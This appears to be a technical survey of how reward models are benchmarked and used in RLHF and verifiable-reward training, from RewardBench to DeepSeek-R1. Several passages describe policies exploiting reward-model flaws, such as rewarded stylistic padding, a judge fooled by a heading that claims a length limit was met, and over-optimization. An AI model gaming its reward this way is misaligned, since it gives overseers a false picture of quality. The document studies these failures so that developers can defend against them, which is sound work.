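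## How good a reward model needs to be: benchmarks and training results, 2024 to 2026

Anyone who uses RLHF has to choose a reward model from several of their own or from the dozens that others have published. The surest way to compare them is to train a policy against each one, but this is too expensive to do routinely, so developers want a cheaper test that predicts the result. Before 2024 they mostly measured accuracy on human comparisons held out from training. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) put the ceiling on this accuracy at 60–70% because raters disagree with one another, so a low score could mean either a weak reward model or noisy labels.

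### RewardBench

RewardBench, which came out in March 2024, instead uses pairs with a clear reason why one answer is better. It has 2,985 prompts in four main sections, and people checked the chosen and rejected answers:

| Section | Pairs | Typical contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong model's answer and a much weaker model's |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A good answer and a polished answer to a slightly different question |
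| Safety | 740 | A refusal and a dangerous answer, or a helpful answer and a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code and code with a bug, or a correct and an incorrect mathematical solution |

The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the pair right if the chosen answer scores higher. Random guessing gets 50% of pairs right. A fifth section, made up of older preference test sets, counts half as much as the others.

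The benchmark can also test models trained with DPO by using their implicit rewards. The largest Tülu 2 model was right on 97.5% of the Chat pairs but only 52.8% of the older human comparisons. Several ordinary reward models a tenth of its size were right on about 75% of those older comparisons. A good DPO policy is therefore not necessarily a good general-purpose reward model.

Early RewardBench scores varied widely. The best open model in the original paper averaged 89.0, and most of the top 20 scored below 80. Later models passed 95, but by then a higher score meant little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer benchmarks could rise, fall or stay the same. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so the ranking included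 fewer independent successes than it appeared to.

A reward model can score well on RewardBench and still be misled by style. One of Skywork AI's earlier reward models, with 27 billion parameters, scored 94.3 on RewardBench. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and incorrect answers, it was right 88.9% of the time when style favored the correct answer but only 42.1% of the time, worse than guessing, when style favored the wrong one.

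### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) pointed out that the standard practice of measuring accuracy on a fixed set of pairs still lacked good evidence that it predicts a policy's performance. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested this directly. They chose nine reward models, mostly strong performers on RewardBench, and had each one score 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and an answer from a random position in the ranking became the rejected one. The team trained one copy of Llama on each set of pairs with DPO, then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days, where visitors cast 12,190 blind votes:

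| Reward model used for training | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best policy's lead of 38 points over the starting model means it would win about 55% of direct comparisons. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including Nvidia's, which was by far the largest. Among these nine, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse policies.

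Frick and colleagues then looked for measurements that would have predicted the ranking. One part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 20 models. The other contains 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, each with 32 attempts by the same model, so the reward model must distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones written in a similar style.

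Accuracy on individual Arena votes best predicted the policies' Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked the 20 models overall barely predicted those scores. Accuracy in a reward model's weakest categories predicted them slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.80. The team suggests this is because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

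These correlations come from only nine reward models, one starting policy and one training method, DPO. With nine points, the usual 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The best predictor and the outcome also both came from Chatbot Arena voters, so the result mainly shows how to choose a reward model for pleasing those voters.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the aging original RewardBench in June 2025 and has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from users of AI models, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them.

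| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often subtle ones |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | Incorrect solutions |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that calls for a refusal |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
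| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other answers are equally right |

In every domain except Ties, the reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. This is much harder than judging pairs. If a reward model is right on 80% of pairs and its mistakes are independent, it scores the right answer above all three wrong ones only 51% of the time.

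Ties uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on every right answer scoring above every wrong one, and the rest on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. If red scores 2.0, green 1.8 and brown 0.5, the gap is 1.3 and the spread is 0.2, so the reward model passes. If red scored 4.0 instead, the spread would be 2.2 and the model would fail. Training against it would push the policy toward always saying red more strongly than it would push it away from wrong answers.

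Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Most of the leading models got fewer than half of the precise-instruction prompts right.

The team tested how well the benchmark predicts best-of-N results by using 113 reward models to select from 16 answers generated by an early version of Tülu 3, Ai2's post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks covered mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual questions and instruction-following. A reward model's average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the performance of the answers it selected. The factuality domain was the best single predictor.

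### Seventeen PPO runs

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu 3 model with PPO. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version that Ai2 had trained with DPO averaged 60.3. That version was trained on the Tülu preference data, as were most of the reward models.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
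| Tülu base, data that included the Tülu preferences | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu base, deliberately reversed labels in training | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tülu base, only Skywork's preference data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The three sabotaged reward models did badly, so the benchmark can identify a clearly unfit reward model. Above a score of about 50, higher scores no longer meant better PPO results. Across the nine reward models in the top row, the PPO results differ by only 1.2 points, and the best result came from a reward model that scored just 55.5.

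The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-N results, yet one of them improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their post-training, so a reward model can be a poor match for a policy even when the two are fairly closely related. Training data does not explain the whole gap between the Llama-based and Tülu-based reward models, because when both used only the Tülu preferences, one Llama-based model reached 56.4 and the Tülu-based ones reached at least 59.5. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap either.

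The cause is unclear. Reward models ranked answers from their own base model's family higher than other reward models did, so a Llama-based reward model might pull a Tülu policy toward answers like Llama's, but the team did not test this. The finding also rests on three reward models from one other lineage and a single policy. The team excluded reward models with a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because using one in PPO is complicated.

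Other benchmarks would not have given better guidance. On these 17 reward models, the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations correlated with RewardBench 2 at 0.89 or higher, and all of them overrated the mismatched models. The weak relationships that Liu et al. and Frick et al. found were mostly among top reward models. Benchmarks agree much more when some candidates are terrible than when all are good, and developers usually have to choose among good ones.

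Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than download the model itself. Among the 120 reward models they trained, combining the Tülu and Skywork preferences gave better average scores than either dataset alone, whatever the base model. Strengths also carried over from the base model, so reward models built on Qwen were especially good at mathematics. Eight of the 18 best had trained for two passes through the data instead of the usual one.

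### Separating the policy's own answers

Accuracy measures only the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart a reward model puts the answers that the policy is likely to write. They measure this by the reward variance for a prompt $x$,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))^2\big],$$

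where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average reward on that prompt.

Suppose a policy writes two answers with equal probability. One reward model scores them at 0.51 and 0.49, and another at 0.9 and 0.1. Both models score the better answer higher, so their accuracy is the same, and both give an average reward of 0.5. The first model's scores each lie 0.01 from the average, so their variance is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, while the second model's scores each lie 0.4 away, so their variance is $0.4^2 = 0.16$.

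The effect on training follows from the slope of the expected reward. If the policy gives the first answer with probability $p$, raising that answer's logit (the number the network turns into a probability) increases the expected reward at the rate

$$p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2).$$

With $p = 0.5$, the rate is 0.005 for the first reward model and 0.2 for the second, so the first gives a training signal 40 times weaker. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for language models, the time needed to raise either the expected true reward or the expected reward model score by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power $-1/3$.

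A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow to train against. A very inaccurate one can be fast if it gives one good answer a high score and all others low scores, even though it ranks those others in the wrong order. The best reward model also depends on the policy. If a reward model gives a high score only to an excellent answer that the policy never writes, the answers the policy does write all get nearly the same score, and the policy learns almost nothing.

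Best-of-N sampling is different because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-N results much better than PPO results. But they did not measure reward variance, so it may not be what held back the Llama-based reward models.

### Testing the variance result

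Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model's scores as the true reward, as Gao and colleagues did in their over-optimization experiments. They trained five new reward models on answer pairs labeled using those scores, varying the share of pairs that came from the policy's own answers instead of from UltraFeedback. They also made an artificial reward model by dividing the true reward by 1,000 on half the prompts, which shrinks the gaps between scores on those prompts but preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt.

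| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Artificial, perfectly accurate | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

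Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, so the team first rescaled each reward model's scores to an overall variance of 1 across prompts and answers. A figure of 0.630 therefore means that about 63% of the variance is between answers to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts and does not help the policy choose an answer.

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. The artificial reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For about the first pass through the training prompts, one imperfect reward model worked better than training on the true reward. Its advantage did not last, because gains from the imperfect models leveled off sooner and could reverse.

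Halfway through the first pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward across the six reward models, while accuracy on UltraFeedback answers correlated at −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures depend on the setup, and the artificial model strongly influences them. The correlation for variance fell to 0.41 with a 1-billion-parameter policy, and to 0.26 when the policy had first trained on UltraFeedback's answers. High variance alone was also not enough in a separate test of four public reward models. The model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest rise in the true reward.

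### Normalizing rewards within a group

The argument changes with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which became a popular alternative to PPO. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and computes the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. For scores of 0.51 and 0.49, $s$ is 0.01 and the advantages are +1 and −1. For 0.9 and 0.1, $s$ is 0.4 and the advantages are again +1 and −1. The 40-fold difference in the training signal disappears. So would the handicap of Razin and colleagues' artificial reward model, because dividing every reward for a prompt by 1,000 leaves its advantages unchanged.

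However, normalization gives errors the same weight as real differences, so it can't make noisy rankings more reliable. Suppose each score contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true scores of two answers differ by 0.02, the reward model ranks them in the wrong order 39% of the time, and GRPO gives those mistakes as much weight as correct rankings. If the true scores differ by 0.8, the order is almost never wrong. A developer using GRPO therefore needs to compare the gap between answers with the reward model's noise, because the absolute size of the gap matters little.

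Razin and colleagues also used GRPO in their comparison of public reward models across different policies, and they report that the theory's conclusions still apply. They did not repeat the artificial reward model experiment with GRPO, though normalization should make the clearest difference there.

### Errors that do no harm

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mistake's effect depends on the policy. A wrong score hardly matters for an answer the policy almost never writes. In a simplified model where each answer's logit changes independently, the logit grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage, and common answers can take probability away from better ones.

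For example, suppose a policy gives a bad answer 50% of the time, a mediocre one 49% and an excellent one 1%, with true rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. The average reward is 0.304. The mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of $0.49 \times 0.296 \approx 0.145$ and the excellent one's at $0.01 \times 0.696 \approx 0.007$, so training at first mostly reinforces the mediocre answer. If the reward model mistakenly scores the mediocre answer at 0, the error helps, because only the excellent answer's logit grows.

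Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design accuracy measures that weight each mistake by how much harm it does. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

### Larger and cleaner data

Liu and colleagues argue that reward models had stopped improving mainly because of their data. They collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after checking the labels. They trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using the standard Bradley-Terry loss.

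People first labeled a small set of pairs using search engines, language models and code execution. Language models then labeled more pairs, with similar human-labeled examples in the prompt. After each of eight rounds, the team found pairs that its current reward model got wrong and collected more like them, for a total of about a million pairs. It then checked the remaining millions without human help, usually keeping a pair if the reward model agreed with its existing label and having language models judge it again if not.

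The main 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs did not improve the starting reward model, while about 290,000 checked pairs were enough to beat the previous best.

The team also measured how much human checking helped in the first round:

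| Method of checking | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Starting reward model | 71.0 |
| People who saw only the conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| People who also had a description of the task and guidelines for it | 72.1 |
| People who also had search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the gain from unaided raters could be due to chance. The gain from tools is much larger, which suggests that the quick judgments behind many preference datasets add little to an already decent reward model. In a related test, filtering by language models alone added only 0.1 points, though better judges might add more.

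Most of this evidence is benchmark accuracy, and Malik and colleagues' PPO runs showed that a higher benchmark score can make little difference to the trained policy. The style results are more encouraging for training, because style is one of the first things a policy learns to exploit. The 8-billion-parameter model was right 86.5% of the time even when style favored the wrong answer.

### Right for the wrong reasons

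A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, so people can check whether the reasons are sound. Two groups at Alibaba checked the reasons in 2026 using Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data, which includes raters' written explanations. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the criticisms each model wrote with the human rater's. Even among strong models, 20–30% of correct verdicts typically came with flawed criticisms. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model. The problem was rare in mathematics, where a model is unlikely to reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

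A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. If it identifies the better answer in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest, it is right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, broke the raters' explanations into separate reasons and measured how many of them each judge found. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of up to 100 characters for an app called Tips. The human rater preferred the second set of ads because the first left out the app's name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, but noted that the second failed to mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the second set. o3 gave three of the rater's four reasons, while o3-mini gave none and instead praised the emojis and a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters.

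Such a judge would score well on a benchmark and still be easy to exploit, because a policy could learn to add the heading without counting the characters. Among the 19 models, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini found only about half as many of the raters' reasons as o3 did. Even the best models found only about 40% of those reasons.

These figures probably overstate the problem. A judge's reason can be good even if the rater didn't mention it, and the reasons a judge writes may not be what determined its verdict. Still, the reasons appear to matter for training. When the team rewarded a judge for matching the raters' reasons as well as their verdicts, a policy trained against it did 7% better on creative writing than one trained against a judge that was trained on verdicts alone.

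### What to test before choosing a reward model

Public benchmarks are a reasonable way to shortlist reward models for best-of-N sampling. A developer should look at each model's scores in the domains closest to the intended use and in its weakest domain. The developer should then test the shortlisted models by having each one select from 16 or more of the policy's own answers to problems with known solutions.

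Reinforcement learning calls for more tests, using answers from the policy that the developer plans to train:

1. Have careful raters with search and coding tools compare a few hundred pairs of the policy's answers, and measure accuracy on those. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the trained reward model with the best accuracy on UltraFeedback answers had the worst accuracy on the policy's own.
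2. Score about ten answers to each of several hundred prompts, and check how much of the variation lies within prompts. For GRPO, also train a second reward model with a different random seed and see whether the two agree on the order.
3. Add headings, emojis or padding to some answers without improving their content. The scores should not rise.
4. If the reward model writes out its reasons, have an expert check them on a sample of correct verdicts.

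If the best candidate comes from a different model family than the policy, the developer should use its data and training method to train a new reward model from a checkpoint in the policy's family. The last test is a short reinforcement learning run, with the resulting policy evaluated by people or by tests that don't use the reward model. The developer should also compare this policy with one trained with DPO on the same preferences. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, PPO with the best of the 17 reward models beat DPO by only 0.4 points, so a developer may find that a separate reward model isn't worth training.

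## Rewards that can be checked: from Tülu 3 and o1 to DeepSeek-R1

In mathematics, coding and a few other areas, a developer can do without a reward model because a program can check whether an answer is right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same loop as RLHF, but the score comes from that program instead of a model of human preferences.

*Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's book, gives two examples. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20 and puts its final answer in a marked box. The program extracts the number and compares it with 77. In the second, the model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the program runs it on inputs with known outputs. If the user sets a word limit, the program only has to count words. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, though some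 developers give partial credit for passing some of the tests.

The program checks only the result. The model can therefore reach an answer by any method, but a lucky guess after faulty reasoning gets the same reward as a sound solution.

For years, researchers had trained models on whether their answers were correct. The self-taught reasoner (STaR) did so in 2022, and Xu and colleagues used test cases to compute the reward for PPO in their CodeContests experiments. According to Lambert, the main innovation for language models was training them this way while preserving their general abilities.

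### Tülu 3

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and used it as the last stage of training, after SFT and DPO. Lambert recalls that they first planned to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. They changed the name because a test or a word counter can accept many correct answers without comparing them to a reference answer.

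The team collected about 30,000 prompts from three sources: GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the competition problems in a dataset called MATH, and instructions with constraints like those in IFEval. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one earned nothing. PPO then trained the policy on these rewards, with the usual KL penalty. The table shows scores before and after this stage for the three sizes of model:

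| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 42.0 → 43.7 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 59.9 → 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 94.2 → 95.5 |
| IFEval | 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.6 → 83.2 | 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Safety | 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.0 → 88.3 | 85.5 → 86.7 |
| Average of all tests | 64.4 → 64.8 | 75.9 → 76.0 | 79.6 → 80.7 |

Most of these gains are small. Part of the largest, on MATH, recovers points that the 405-billion-parameter model lost during DPO, which had lowered its score from 63.4 to 59.9.

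Over-optimization still occurred. When Lambert and colleagues weakened the KL penalty and the policy moved further from its starting point, its average score across all tests usually fell. They therefore saved the model every 40 to 100 steps and kept a checkpoint that did well on their development tests. Adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward made the results noisier. The reward model was more useful as a starting point for PPO's value function.

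### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI had released a preview of its o1 model in September 2024, two months before Tülu 3. OpenAI said large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning about each question. Improving accuracy through longer reasoning is called inference-time scaling.

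OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the way it computed rewards, and it showed users only a summary of the reasoning. Lambert counts o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first successful deployments of RLVR, but only DeepSeek described its method in enough detail for others to follow.

### Group relative policy optimization

PPO's value function is usually about as large as the policy. It also has to predict the reward from a partial answer, which is very hard when answers contain thousands of tokens of reasoning, because the model may find a mistake near the end and start again. GRPO, which DeepSeek had developed for an earlier mathematics model, drops the value function and compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

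As before, answer $i$ has the advantage $\hat A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/s$, where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong answer gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The two positive advantages and the six negative ones add up to zero.

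More generally, if a fraction $p$ of the answers in a group are correct, the advantages are $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for correct answers and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for wrong ones. In a group of eight, a single correct answer gets +2.65 and a single wrong answer gets −2.65. Rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones therefore have the strongest effect per answer.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of his book, explains that algorithms of this kind share one basic update to the parameters $\theta$:

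$$\Delta\theta \propto \hat A_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

The gradient gives the direction that makes answer $y_i$ more likely, and the advantage sets the sign and size of the step. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Code normally adds a tiny constant to $s$ to avoid dividing zero by zero. Such a group changes the policy only through the KL penalty.

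The difficulty of the training problems therefore matters. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains no correct one 85% of the time, but if it solves the problem half the time, the group is almost never all correct or all incorrect. A variant called DAPO discards the uninformative groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

GRPO's full objective is the average over the group of

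$$\min\big(\rho_i \hat A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi} - 1\right).$$

The clipped part is the same as in PPO, except that $\rho_i$ is the probability ratio for the whole answer. The expression in large brackets estimates the KL divergence. The ratio $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ averages 1 over the policy's own answers, so it cancels the −1. The remaining term, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, averages to the KL divergence.

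InstructGPT-style PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at every token, so longer answers accumulate a larger penalty. GRPO avoids discouraging long reasoning in this way by putting the penalty in the loss instead.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares PPO and GRPO on MATH using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly matched it when the team tuned PPO to rely on the final reward instead of the value function's intermediate estimates. GRPO's advantages are therefore mainly that it uses less compute and is easier to tune.

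### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any SFT. The reward was the sum of two parts, one for a correct result and one for placing the reasoning between the required tags. Training produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero and raised accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7%.

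The model's answers grew longer throughout training, although it was not rewarded for length. It also went back over its work more often, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as reasoning that emerged from reinforcement learning, but pretraining had helped by exposing the model to many worked solutions. These included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it had not included on purpose.

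The run was far larger than those of early RLHF. Each of its 10,400 steps used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total, roughly 20 times as many as InstructGPT's. DeepSeek also constrained the policy much less. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and every 400 steps the current policy replaced the reference model, so the penalty no longer measured distance from the original starting point. A weaker constraint is easier to justify when the reward comes from a checker that doesn't become less accurate on unfamiliar text.

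### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this by building a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in four stages:

1. **First SFT.** DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, and human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in a readable, conversational style. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these.
2. **Reasoning RL.** GRPO trained the result on checkable problems, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language.
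3. **Second SFT.** The new model answered many more problems. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 of its correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
4. **Final RL.** GRPO trained this model on both reasoning problems and general requests.

| Test | R1-Zero | First SFT | Reasoning RL | Second SFT | Final R1 |
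|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena Hard (chat) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

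The first round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points. Reasoning RL then recovered most of that loss but did little for chat, and the Arena Hard score fell slightly. The final model still scored below R1-Zero on the science questions.

R1 roughly matched the December 2024 version of o1, scoring 79.8% on AIME against 79.2%, though o1 scored higher on the science questions. DeepSeek put the cost of R1-Zero, the SFT data and R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. This excludes the much larger cost of pretraining the base model.

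### Where DeepSeek kept reward models

DeepSeek did not use neural reward models to judge either the final answers or the individual steps in reasoning problems. It said that the policy learns to exploit such models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes more computation and complicates the pipeline. This choice limited what the model could practice. The training set left out mathematical proofs, for example, because a program could not easily tell whether a proof written in ordinary language was correct.

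For general requests, DeepSeek still relied on preferences. It trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers labeled by DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. It trained a separate safety model on 106,000 answers marked as safe or unsafe.

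DeepSeek used these reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It had found that longer training against the helpfulness model kept raising the score that model gave, while performance on programming contests fell. This is the familiar pattern of over-optimization, and DeepSeek dealt with it mainly by stopping early.

Those 400 steps probably account for much of the final jump in chat scores, such as the rise from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval. The Arena Hard result needs some caution because DeepSeek-V3 labeled the preference pairs using Arena Hard's own judging prompt, so the reward model learned something close to the test's grading standard.

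### Does RLVR add ability?

A model trained with RLVR answers more problems correctly on the first try. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether it can also solve problems that the original model could not. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 6%, but with 256 attempts it almost certainly solves both. If training raises the first problem to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

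The team found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition problems and held out 821 others:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
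| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In a separate test on the 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23 within 1,024 attempts. An RLVR-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and can make it lose others. But a model distilled by fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its base model at every *k*, presumably because it had learned methods from a stronger teacher.

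With enough attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. To check for this, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The coding results support the same conclusion, and a program is much less likely to pass a set of tests by luck.

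The evidence that training removed abilities is weaker than the evidence that it added none. Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms, and three ended at or slightly above the base model's 69.1% on the held-out problems. The clearer losses came later in the GRPO run, which by step 450 had gone through its 2,000 problems nearly 30 times. By then, pass@1 was still rising quickly on the training problems but hardly at all on the held-out ones, so overfitting may explain part of the decline. R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps but went through its data only 1.6 times.

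GRPO's formula suggests why new abilities are hard to gain. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that problems at the edge of a model's ability most need new methods, but the model's samples for them are all wrong, so there is nothing to reinforce. It argues that a curriculum, which orders the training problems so that earlier ones prepare the model for later ones, can move this limit.

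Longer training runs are another way past this limit. In 2025, Nvidia's ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much larger runs, or agents that act over many turns, would give a different result.

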